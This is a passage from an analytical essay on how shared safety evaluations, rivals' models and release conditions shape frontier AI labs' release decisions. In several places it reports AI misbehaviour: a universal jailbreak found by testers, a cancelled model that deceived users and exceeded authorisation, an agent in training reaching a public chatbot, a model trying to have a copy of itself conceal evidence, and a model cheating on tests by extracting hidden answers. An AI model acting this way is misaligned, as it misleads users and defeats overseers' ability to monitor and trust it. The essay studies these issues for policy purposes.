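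Anthropic quadrupled the number of organisations with access to Mythos Preview after the model's AISI score of 6 of 10 in May. If the score had controlled access, one might have expected Anthropic to become more restrictive. This is weak evidence about anchoring, though, since Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model because it was so capable.

OpenAI restricted particular uses of GPT-5.5. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI can also review, restrict or ban accounts that show signs of misuse. Security professionals who prove their identity can apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme for help that the public version blocks, such as large-scale searches for vulnerabilities. Both companies therefore limited their models' most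 dangerous cyber skills to vetted users, but OpenAI gave the public access to the rest of GPT-5.5, while Mythos Preview was not released to the public at all.

AISI's test of these safeguards had a clearer effect than its capability score. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying partly on other outside testers. The final set-up blocked the verified high-severity jailbreaks those testers had found. AISI's evaluation had a documented influence on OpenAI, and this looks like ordinary learning because OpenAI was trying to fix a specific flaw that AISI had found.

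The two companies' approaches moved closer over the following months. In April, Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available and would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which the blogger thezvi describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* as Anthropic's way of releasing a Mythos-class model with additional safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 remained available only to vetted partners.

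OpenAI, by contrast, first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It says it limited the preview because the US government asked it to. The government also affected access to Mythos 5. According to the notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company restored the model for a set of American organisations after the government approved this and lifted export controls. The limited releases of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 therefore may not reflect an industry norm or the influence of shared scores.

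### Biology: the same safeguards, different conclusions

In 2025 three developers took similar precautions against biological weapons within about ten weeks. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. On 17 July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence. Two weeks later Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with such weapons, and added safeguards.

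Anthropic moved first, and its decision may have influenced the others. The companies may instead have reached the same problem at about the same time, since they were training on similar scientific literature and improving their models at similar speeds. OpenAI had already written in February 2025 that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. The companies also used some of the same tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which could have led them to similar decisions. The order of the announcements isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

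By 2026 the safeguards were routine at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies described their models' risk differently. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had not crossed the higher of its two biological thresholds, for novel weapons. It did not decide whether the model had crossed the lower one, for known weapons, but it applied classifiers that block dangerous answers anyway.

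The evidence behind Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview was mixed:

- On the virology test the model scored 57.4%, far above the expert average, the level that Anthropic treats as notable. Opus 4.6 had already passed that level with 48.3%.
- In a trial, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 errors that would each ruin the procedure. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of them on average, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.
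- More than a dozen specialists tried to plan an attack with the model's help. The median specialist gave it 2 out of 4 for usefulness, which Anthropic counts as a meaningful sign of the lower threshold. No one gave it a 4.

The public test alone would have given Anthropic a strong signal. The private protocol trial suggested the opposite, and the company left the question unresolved.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a firmer label, High, although its evidence was also mixed and none of the results below required that label on its own. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test, found that the later of two pre-release versions exceeded all the human expert scores on its tests of biological knowledge. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found no broad increase in dangerous capabilities over a version of GPT-5 without refusals. The standard model scored below the experts' consensus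 answers on two of OpenAI's own tests.

Developers' safeguards match better than their conclusions partly because a company that has already built safeguards can apply them to its next model with fairly little extra work. Anthropic writes that it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold when the necessary protections are already in place, because the answer then matters less to its overall assessment. This is reasonable, but it makes anchoring harder to detect. If a shared score shifted Anthropic's estimate up or down by a third, the same classifiers would still be running and outsiders would see no change.

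Developers still do not take precautions automatically in every case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes the first Instant model that the company treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI later gave all three GPT-5.6 models the same two ratings. Google's 2025 precautions fit the same general pattern, but the fact that three companies agreed in 2025 does not show that all three still agreed a year later.

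### A release that OpenAI cancelled on its own evidence

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 for reasons that no shared capability test covers. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what it had done.

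Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. The comparison Jain described was therefore with OpenAI's own earlier model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh greater persistence against staying within limits.

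No known shared baseline required the cancellation. Capability thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was how it tended to behave. Developers have no common limit on models deceiving users or exceeding authorisation.

A shared evaluation could still have influenced the people who made the decision. On 28 September, the day the cancellation became public, AISI published a result on GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had already released. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim trusts, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Jain described the same kind of fault. If AISI had told OpenAI beforehand, the finding might have made OpenAI's staff less tolerant of similar behaviour in the successor. But no public information shows when OpenAI received the result, and the matching date doesn't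 show that it affected the decision.

OpenAI was also under other pressures. In July its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Sam Altman had just backed calls for slower development. On 20 September an agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but managers who had just dealt with that incident might have judged any model that exceeded its authority more severely.

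Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that month, whereas OpenAI cancelled a model over its behaviour. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber evaluations had made it less certain. No common test of deception or scope covers all these models, so it is impossible to say which company accepted more risk.

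### Why matching decisions don't prove anchoring

Two developers that restrict similar models may both be responding to the same facts, and they may also face the same legal requirements. Under Anthropic's compliance framework, for example, an incident is catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and any company under the same rules has to look for the same harms. Governments can also ask several developers for the same restriction, as the American government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

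The companies also draw on some of the same people. SecureBio supplied tests to Anthropic and evaluated GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who joined AISI as chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People with similar training may reach similar conclusions without looking at one another's scores.

Matching decisions by developers are only weak evidence of anchoring. For example, if two developers each have a 90% chance of restricting a dangerous model on their own evidence, and they decide independently, both will restrict it 81% of the time. If anchoring on a shared warning would raise this to 95%, an observer who initially gave anchoring a 50% probability should raise that only to about 54% after seeing both developers restrict the model.

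Different decisions don't rule out anchoring either. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, suppose Northgate and a rival both add stronger safeguards above 50. Kestrel scores 90 on Northgate's own tests, the rival's model scores 60 on the rival's tests, and both models score 20 on a shared evaluation. If the shared result should have a weight of 0.2, the companies' final estimates should be 76 and 52, and both should add safeguards. If both companies give it a weight of 0.5 instead, their estimates are 55 and 40, and only Northgate adds safeguards. The same bias in both companies has then led them to different decisions.

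None of these cases provides direct causal evidence that a shared capability score changed a release decision. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak shows that developers respond to outside testers, and Anthropic's revised risk level shows that outside events can change a published judgement. In both cases the company had learned something relevant, and neither case shows whether it gave a shared score too much weight.

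### The study that is missing

Researchers could measure anchoring by giving everyone the same information and changing only which number they see first. AISI's April results would suit this well. Over ten runs, Mythos Preview finished 30% of the runs and completed 69% of the steps on average. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds much more alarming.

The researchers would recruit safety staff from several developers and testing bodies. Half, chosen at random, would see the 30% figure first, and the rest would see the 69% figure first. Everyone would then receive both figures, the full AISI results and the same file of the developer's private evidence. Each participant would estimate the risk and choose a public release, a limited release or no release. A difference between the groups too large to be due to chance would mean that the first figure still had some influence on their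 answers.

A moderate sample would be enough for this. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the difference to be detected, measured in standard deviations. The average effect in Schley and Weingarten's summary of anchoring research was 0.825, and detecting an effect that large would take about 24 people per group. An effect half that size would take about 94 per group, which would probably require several companies to take part.

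Nobody's sales or reputation would depend on the answer in this experiment. A second study could address that weakness by using real launches. A testing institute would decide at random whether a developer receives its score before or after writing down a risk estimate and provisional release conditions. Every developer would get the score before its final decision, so nobody would release a model without knowing about a serious warning.

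Comparing the provisional decisions would show the score's total influence on developers, including justified influence. This would be slow, because the researchers would need roughly 180 launches to reliably detect a difference if 50% of teams without the score and 70% of teams with it proposed a restriction. Numerical estimates would probably give an answer sooner than yes-or-no decisions. The hard part would be getting companies to hand over drafts they now keep private, though embedded evaluators like Anthropic's could collect them at the time.

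## How do rivals' models become the reference point?

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider how much risk their models add beyond the risk from competitors' models. If a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, such a company might therefore weaken its own. This can happen without any bias in the company's judgement, because the comparison with rivals is already part of its policy.

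### Subtracting a rival's score

These companies estimate marginal risk, measured against whatever attackers can already use. Suppose Northgate is about to release its model Kestrel, which solved 55% of the company's hacking tasks. The best tools a criminal gang could otherwise get would solve 15%, so Kestrel adds 40 percentage points. Then a rival releases a model that, according to a government institute, solves 50% of similar tasks. Kestrel now adds only 5 points, although it has not changed.

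Northgate depends on the institute's report because it can't easily test the rival's model on its own. It could pay for access like any customer, but the model's refusals and the rival's classifiers would lower the score, and only the rival can supply a version without them.

An error in the published figure also matters more when Northgate subtracts that figure than when it averages a shared result with its own. In the earlier averaging example, the right weight for the shared result was 0.2, so a ten-point error in it would move Northgate's estimate by two points. In a subtraction, the same error moves the answer by all ten. If the rival's model really solves only 40% of the tasks, Kestrel adds 15 points, not the 5 Northgate thinks it adds. Chance alone could produce an error of this size. If each score comes from its own set of 40 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about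 22 points either way.

Developers also judge safety by comparing new models with earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum lists these "relative capability assessments" among the common types of test. For example, a developer might check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe enough to release. The developer then relies on the earlier safety judgement as well as the earlier score. If that judgement depended on safeguards that the new model lacks, a lower score doesn't show that the new model is safe.

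### What the companies' policies allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the most detailed conditions. OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may do this only if:

- it judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
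- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition stops the least protective company from using the clause to lower its protection, but it lets more careful companies drop almost to that company's level. Suppose three companies with protection levels of 30, 50 and 70 all adopt this clause. The company at 30 can't use it, because neither of the others is less protective. The other two could drop to 31 without breaking the last condition. Only the first condition might prevent that, and the clause does not define "meaningfully".

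OpenAI also takes rivals' models into account in a less visible way. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leaders, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It reviews other companies' models that have crossed OpenAI's thresholds, along with public evidence of their safeguards. Under the framework, the three conditions do not apply to this review. OpenAI would have to announce a formal adjustment, but outsiders might not notice if the group became more tolerant in an ordinary decision because rivals had already raised the baseline. The framework does not show whether either has happened.

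OpenAI's capability levels depend less on rivals' releases. Its High level for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, so a competitor's launch can't move a model below High. It can only affect which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient for that level. OpenAI kept the 2021 comparison in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models as sources for assessing risk. The conditions for adjusting safeguards may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework on 18 August because the document no longer fits the systems it is building.

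In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind writes that adopting certain mitigations would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is a good reason to want common rules. It could also become a reason to do less when competitors do little, although the statement does not commit Google DeepMind to matching them.

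Anthropic made its lead over rivals a factor in a larger decision, whether to stop development. It had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic would have to judge its lead partly from published results. For example, AISI's 2026 reports showed GPT-5.5 finishing the simulated network attack within weeks of Mythos Preview, which might suggest that any lead was short. A shared test could therefore affect whether Anthropic pauses even if it didn't change how dangerous Anthropic thought its own model was.

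Outsiders can't easily tell whether a change like this one is a sensible adaptation or a retreat unless companies publish a log of changes with reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that some companies' commitments weakened from one version to the next without clear justification.

### The European Union's narrower comparison

European rules also let developers compare a new model with an older one, but they require evidence that a company rarely has about a rival's model. Developers of the most advanced models can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show compliance with part of the EU's AI Act. If a new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model, its developer has lighter duties in at least two areas.

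The first is outside testing. Companies that sign the Code normally have to get independent evaluators to test their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can prove its model "similarly safe" to one whose compliance is already established. It is also exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second is publication. Companies should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to reduce risks, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says they don't have to for a model that meets the criteria.

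To qualify, the company needs comparable benchmark results and similarities in other characteristics, such as architecture. Developers can usually get this information only for their own models. Northgate therefore couldn't skip outside testing just because an institute had published a similar score for a rival's model, since it wouldn't know how the rival had built that model.

The provision is most useful within one company's family of models. A speaker in the recorded talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to Sonnet and Haiku, it has few further duties for those two and can concentrate on Opus.

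This is a sensible way to save work, and the developer knows far more about its reference model than it could learn from a rival's published score. But "similarly safe" allows small increases in risk, which could build up if a model that passed by comparison became the reference for the next one, instead of every comparison going back to a model that has had the full assessment.

### A rating scale whose zero moves

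In autumn 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework that builds the moving comparison into its scores. Companies currently rate the seriousness of jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, on scales of their own. The Forum wants one scale for all of them, roughly like the one that security teams use for software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft concerns cyberattacks and gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

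| | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

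The scores measure how serious a jailbreak is and how likely attackers are to find and use it, and they combine into a rating from low to critical. The score for capability gain matters most because it limits how much the others can change the rating. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, its ease of use has little effect on the rating.

The zero point for capability gain moves because the set of "existing models and tools" keeps growing. A jailbreak that gives attackers a new ability in 2026 could score 0 in 2028 if free models offer the same ability by then. The top of the scale depends on the jailbroken model, but the zero point depends on what else attackers can get. Even a jailbreak that removes every safeguard should score 0 if the model without safeguards would be no better than the alternatives.

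Anthropic illustrated the effect in an earlier draft scale, published in July 2026. It imagined a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw then, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating. Anthropic wrote that "the level changes because the baseline moved". Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's draft and the Forum's strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's.

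Anthropic already uses this comparison for Claude Fable 5. It tries to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. If many of those models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find it too, so that defenders can fix it. A competitor's release can therefore change what Anthropic's classifiers ought to block.

A baseline that rises as freely available models improve makes sense for a security team deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because the team should concentrate on those that give attackers something new. But it is a poor way to track danger over time. If the number of critical ratings fell by half between 2026 and 2028, readers could not tell from the ratings alone whether companies had improved their safeguards or freely available models had become so dangerous that jailbreaking the best models no longer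 added much.

The Forum stresses that a 0 means companies should deal with a jailbreak through their ordinary policies, not that the jailbreak is harmless. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft in the meantime.

### Ten small increases

A moving baseline can let risk rise a long way without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the risk from publicly available models is 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each new release may add at most 5 points to the level after the previous release. If ten releases each add 4 points, all ten pass and the risk rises to 60. If developers had kept comparing new models with the original 20, the second release would have failed because it raised the risk to 28, above the limit of 25.

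The ten releases could come from two companies taking turns. Each would add 20 points in steps of 4 and could truthfully say that it never broke the limit. Neither would have any reason to feel responsible for the other's 20 points, and perhaps not even for its own, since each step started from a level its competitor had set.

A limit of 5 points also requires more precision than most tests have. If these were percentage points on a test, and each model were given its own set of tasks, developers would need about 770 tasks per model to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 5 points. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 tasks. With less precise tests, some releases that added 7 or 8 points would also pass.

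The example assumes that nothing else reduces the risk. If defenders fixed enough software between releases to lower the risk by 3 points each time, the total would rise by 13 points instead of 40. Finding this out would still require measuring the total, which a developer that looks only at the latest step doesn't need to do.

A fixed baseline, however, can fail a model even when blocking it would not reduce the risk. Suppose an eleventh model is as dangerous as the tenth and equally easy to misuse. It fails under the fixed baseline because the risk is 40 points above its starting level. But if the ten earlier models remain available, blocking the eleventh may leave the risk at 60.

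### Does withholding an available capability protect anyone?

Supporters of marginal-risk assessment start from that eleventh model. If a gang can already get the same help elsewhere, keeping Kestrel off the market does not protect the hospital, and it takes a useful tool away from the people who defend its network. Customers who would have used Kestrel may also move to a rival with weaker safeguards. GovAI says this kind of assessment is often appropriate because it shows how much a company's model increases risk. Without such a comparison, a company might spend months protecting information that anyone can find with a search engine.

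This argument is strong when the existing alternative is equivalent. It is weaker when companies compare only what their models can do, because equally capable models can differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the cost of getting past safeguards differs more than a hundredfold across four leading models. A rival's high test score therefore doesn't prove that attackers can use the capability behind it. For the same reason, a model that only fifty vetted organisations can use shouldn't count as available to criminals. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 counts only "widely available" models, while OpenAI's clause also covers a system that another company has developed but not released.

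Some attackers won't switch to a weakly protected alternative even when one exists. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Half try Kestrel first, and the other half use a rival's model that helps everyone. Kestrel refuses all 50 of its users, and 30% of them give up instead of trying the rival, so Kestrel's safeguards prevent 15 attempts. If Northgate removed them because the rival has none, attempts would rise from 85 to 100, an increase of about 18%. Google DeepMind is right that mitigation works better when every company adopts it, but in this example one company's safeguards still prevent some attempts.

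A competitor's model may also be withdrawn. Tom's Hardware mentions a 2026 incident that made Claude Fable 5 temporarily unavailable, so even a major model can become unavailable at short notice. If Northgate publishes Kestrel's weights because a competitor already sells the same capability, it can't recall them when the competitor closes its service or improves its safeguards. Kestrel's release could then be the only reason the capability is still available, even if it added nothing at the time.

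Critics also worry about the incentive to release second. Suppose Northgate and a competitor each have a model that would add 20 points of risk, and both follow the 5-point limit, so neither can release first. If a third company without any such rule releases an equivalent model, the other two would add almost no further risk and both would pass, so the least careful company has in effect decided for all three. Northgate would also gain from any published result that made the third company's model look more dangerous, so it would have little reason to question a score that was too high.

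OpenAI's conditions reduce this problem. Northgate would have to confirm what the third company had done, admit publicly that it was adjusting its safeguards, and keep them stronger than that company's. Northgate would be under less pressure to be careful if it could simply count the competitor's release as part of background risk.

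## Can a shared assessment replace a developer's own?

A developer that subtracts a rival's published score from its own already lets outsiders do part of its risk assessment, and it could let them do more. If a government institute tests Kestrel and finds little danger, Northgate might skip its own assessment and release the model based on the institute's report. Relying on the report would be reasonable for the parts of the judgement that are the same for every developer, but other parts depend on facts only Northgate has or choices only Northgate makes.

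### Which parts carry over?

A developer can reuse another party's threat scenario if both fear the same attacker. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the decision that a test has to support. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year and one territory, so the test doesn't need a nuclear scenario if that territory has no nuclear plants. The example also assumes that the attackers are insiders who already know the network. Help with scouting it from outside adds little for them, so the test should focus on help with moving from one machine to the next, whereas an official who feared outsiders would want a different test.

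Northgate could therefore borrow a scenario, but it would have to check it against its own customers and the places where it sells Kestrel. A government institute has one advantage, since it may know things about real attackers that governments keep secret from companies.

Once the scenario fits, the test items carry over almost completely. Human baselines, the scores that people get on the same test, also carry over because they don't depend on which company built the model. This is useful because they are expensive to collect. The test conditions still have to match, however. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) mentions the time people had, their incentives, their expertise and whether they could look things up. For example, a baseline from virologists working without the internet is a poor comparison for a model that can search it.

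A developer can reuse only part of the elicitation from a shared assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice have to match their elicitation both to the abilities of likely misusers and to the model's "expected use context". Outside evaluators can match the misusers' abilities, because a gang has the same money and skills whichever model it uses. But the use context varies by product. If Northgate sells Kestrel with a tool for running code and a rival offers only a chat window, the same elicitation won't suit both.

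Safeguard test results for one product hardly apply to another, because each product has its own controls and customers. If Northgate retrains Kestrel's classifier next month, even its own result will be out of date. Northgate chooses the release conditions, so an outside body can take them into account but can't discover them by testing the model.

Outsiders can also miss the risks of a model's use inside the company before release, when engineers may give it access to code and servers. The OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September 2026 was still in training. METR's (2026) June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drew on incidents that OpenAI had found by monitoring its internal use of the model and had chosen to share. In some of them, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR worries that later models may learn to evade such monitoring.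 It thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot check for this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

The last part is tolerance of risk, which no test can measure. Two companies could agree on every fact about Kestrel and still disagree about whether the benefits to hospital defenders justify the danger to hospitals. But the people at risk mostly have no say in Northgate's decisions, which is a good reason not to leave this part to Northgate alone. A legislature could set a limit for everyone, but it would be replacing Northgate's judgement because it has the authority to do so, not because it has better evidence, as an institute might.

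### A score belongs to a model in a particular setup

Even the parts that carry over apply only under certain conditions. For example, a score depends on the harness, the software that presents the task to a model, keeps track of earlier steps and carries out the model's actions. Suppose the institute gives Kestrel the same 40 hacking tasks twice. Kestrel solves 18 with the standard harness the institute uses for every company's models, and 30 with a harness Northgate designed to help Kestrel manage information over a long task.

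Neither score is wrong. Readers need the first to tell whether Kestrel is better than a competitor's model, but they may learn more from the second about what a customer could do with Kestrel and Northgate's own tools.

The rules for scoring can matter just as much. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

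| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, and thinks that prompts and exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A developer that adopted METR's conclusion in place of its own assessment would be relying partly on another developer's testing.

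The time horizon measures general capabilities, not how much a model would help with a weapon or a cyberattack. But dangerous-capability tests also depend on their setup. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% in an attack on AISI's simulated company network, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never completes the attack on the smaller budget might complete it on a larger one. Anterola and colleagues therefore want any common threshold to specify both the token budget and the harness.

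A fixed token budget can still be too small. If the institute stopped testing at 100 million tokens but a ransom would pay for a billion, Northgate would have to test further or allow for a higher success rate than the institute measured.

### Why a warning carries over better than an all-clear

If the institute gets Kestrel to take over the simulated network, then Kestrel can do it, even if someone else's weaker attempt fails. If the institute fails, Kestrel may be unable to do it, or the institute may have used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too small a budget. A low score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do.

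A positive finding can change a developer's estimate much more than a negative one. Suppose Northgate thinks there is a 30% chance that Kestrel has some dangerous skill. The institute's testers would find the skill 60% of the time if Kestrel has it, and would raise a false alarm 2% of the time if it doesn't. Northgate should then raise its estimate to about 93% after a positive finding, but lower it only to about 15% after a negative one.

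Better testers might find the skill 90% of the time. A positive finding would then raise the probability to 95%, hardly more than with the weaker testers, but a negative finding would lower it to 4%. Northgate can therefore act on the institute's warning without knowing much about how hard the testers tried, but it needs to know this before acting on an all-clear, because the remaining risk is almost four times as high with the weaker testers.

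Small samples add to the asymmetry. One success in ten runs is enough to show that a model can complete an attack, but ten failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, and a 26% success rate would be useful to attackers who could try repeatedly.

Negative findings can also become outdated, because people often discover better prompts and tools soon after a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that developers leave a margin for such improvements or treat a result as valid only for a limited time. A positive finding doesn't become outdated in this way as long as the model stays the same. The Forum also points out that tests usually examine one model at a time. If one model is good at planning an attack and another at carrying it out, an attacker could combine them, even if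 each had a reassuring score on its own.

Warnings can also be wrong, because a model may cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, or may have seen the answers in training. If false alarms occurred 10% of the time instead of 2%, a positive finding from the weaker testers would mean a 72% probability that the model has the capability, not 93%. Even a correct warning may reveal little about the risk from Northgate's product. The institute may have tested a copy that never refuses and has no classifier, while the version Northgate's customers use can refuse and has one. The finding then shows that the model has the skill, but Northgate still has to work out who could use it. A warning about a rival's model is a good reason to check Kestrel, but it doesn't establish anything about Kestrel itself.

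Companies have the strongest commercial reason to rely on someone else's all-clear, because it saves them testing and safeguards, whereas a warning means more of one or the other. But all-clears are also the results that carry over worst. An institute could make its all-clears more useful by publishing how long it tried to elicit dangerous capabilities, which methods it used and which attempts nearly worked.

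### One test result, three ways to release the model

Suppose the institute's finding about Kestrel is correct and the setup matches Northgate's product. Northgate still can't read a release decision off the score. The missing step is the factor that Anterola and colleagues apply for release conditions, here written *s*:

harm under a release condition = *s* × harm under public API access.

An API, or application programming interface, lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

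In an invented example, Kestrel would add 100 units of harm a year through a public API, and Northgate may add at most 200. If Northgate gives access only to vetted security firms and *s* is 0.1, the added harm is 10 units. If it publishes the weights and *s* is 3, the added harm is 300. With the same test result, Kestrel stays within the limit as a public service or under restricted access, but exceeds it as a download.

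Anterola and colleagues use values of their own, and apply them to a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview:

| Release condition | Value of *s* | Added cyber harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1.00 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for trusted customers | 0.001 to 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

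Nobody has measured these values of *s*, which Anterola and colleagues call "uncited author priors". With their value of 2 for open weights, Kestrel would add exactly 200 units, which is the limit, so the decision would depend on an assumption. The dollar figures are no more reliable. They scale with an estimate of global cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out everything defenders would gain from the model. The value for internal use covers insiders who misuse the model and outsiders who steal it, but not a model that exceeds its authority inside the company.

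Still, the calculation suggests that harm depends much more on the release conditions than on a shared test score. In this model, the harm from a public API is about $49.9 billion if the AI system never completes AISI's network attack and $67.9 billion if it completes six runs in ten, an increase of about 36%. Releasing the weights openly instead of limiting access to trusted customers multiplies the harm by more than 400. Other assumptions would give other ratios, but the values of *s* would have to be wildly wrong for the test score to matter more than the release conditions.

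The value for trusted customers also depends on the threat scenario. It ranges from 0.001 for unskilled attackers, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.090 for state-backed attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. Restricting release to trusted customers could therefore work well against the gang that worries Northgate but much less well against an intelligence service.

Anterola and colleagues break *s* down further:

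*s* = access × capability kept × throughput × detection failure + leakage.

For example, say that a fifth of the attackers who could use a public API get a trusted account. The model is just as capable for them, but usage limits halve the number of attacks they can attempt, and Northgate's monitoring misses 80% of the misuse. Leakage, such as theft of the weights, adds 0.02. Then *s* is 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.02, which is 0.1. If identity checks were weak and three fifths of the attackers got accounts, *s* would rise to 0.26.

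A shared capability test provides none of these numbers. Northgate could estimate them from its records of fake customers, banned accounts and attempted break-ins, and an outside auditor could check the estimates, but only with Northgate's cooperation. For the model in the table, keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require safeguards that cut exposure to about 1.5% of a public API's level. Anterola and colleagues offer this as a target for auditors to test, and do not claim that any existing safeguards meet it. They want their common threshold to trigger stronger safeguards and closer scrutiny, but they leave each company to assess for itself whether to release a model. Such a system would allow Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to be released differently.

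### How much can outside evaluators see?

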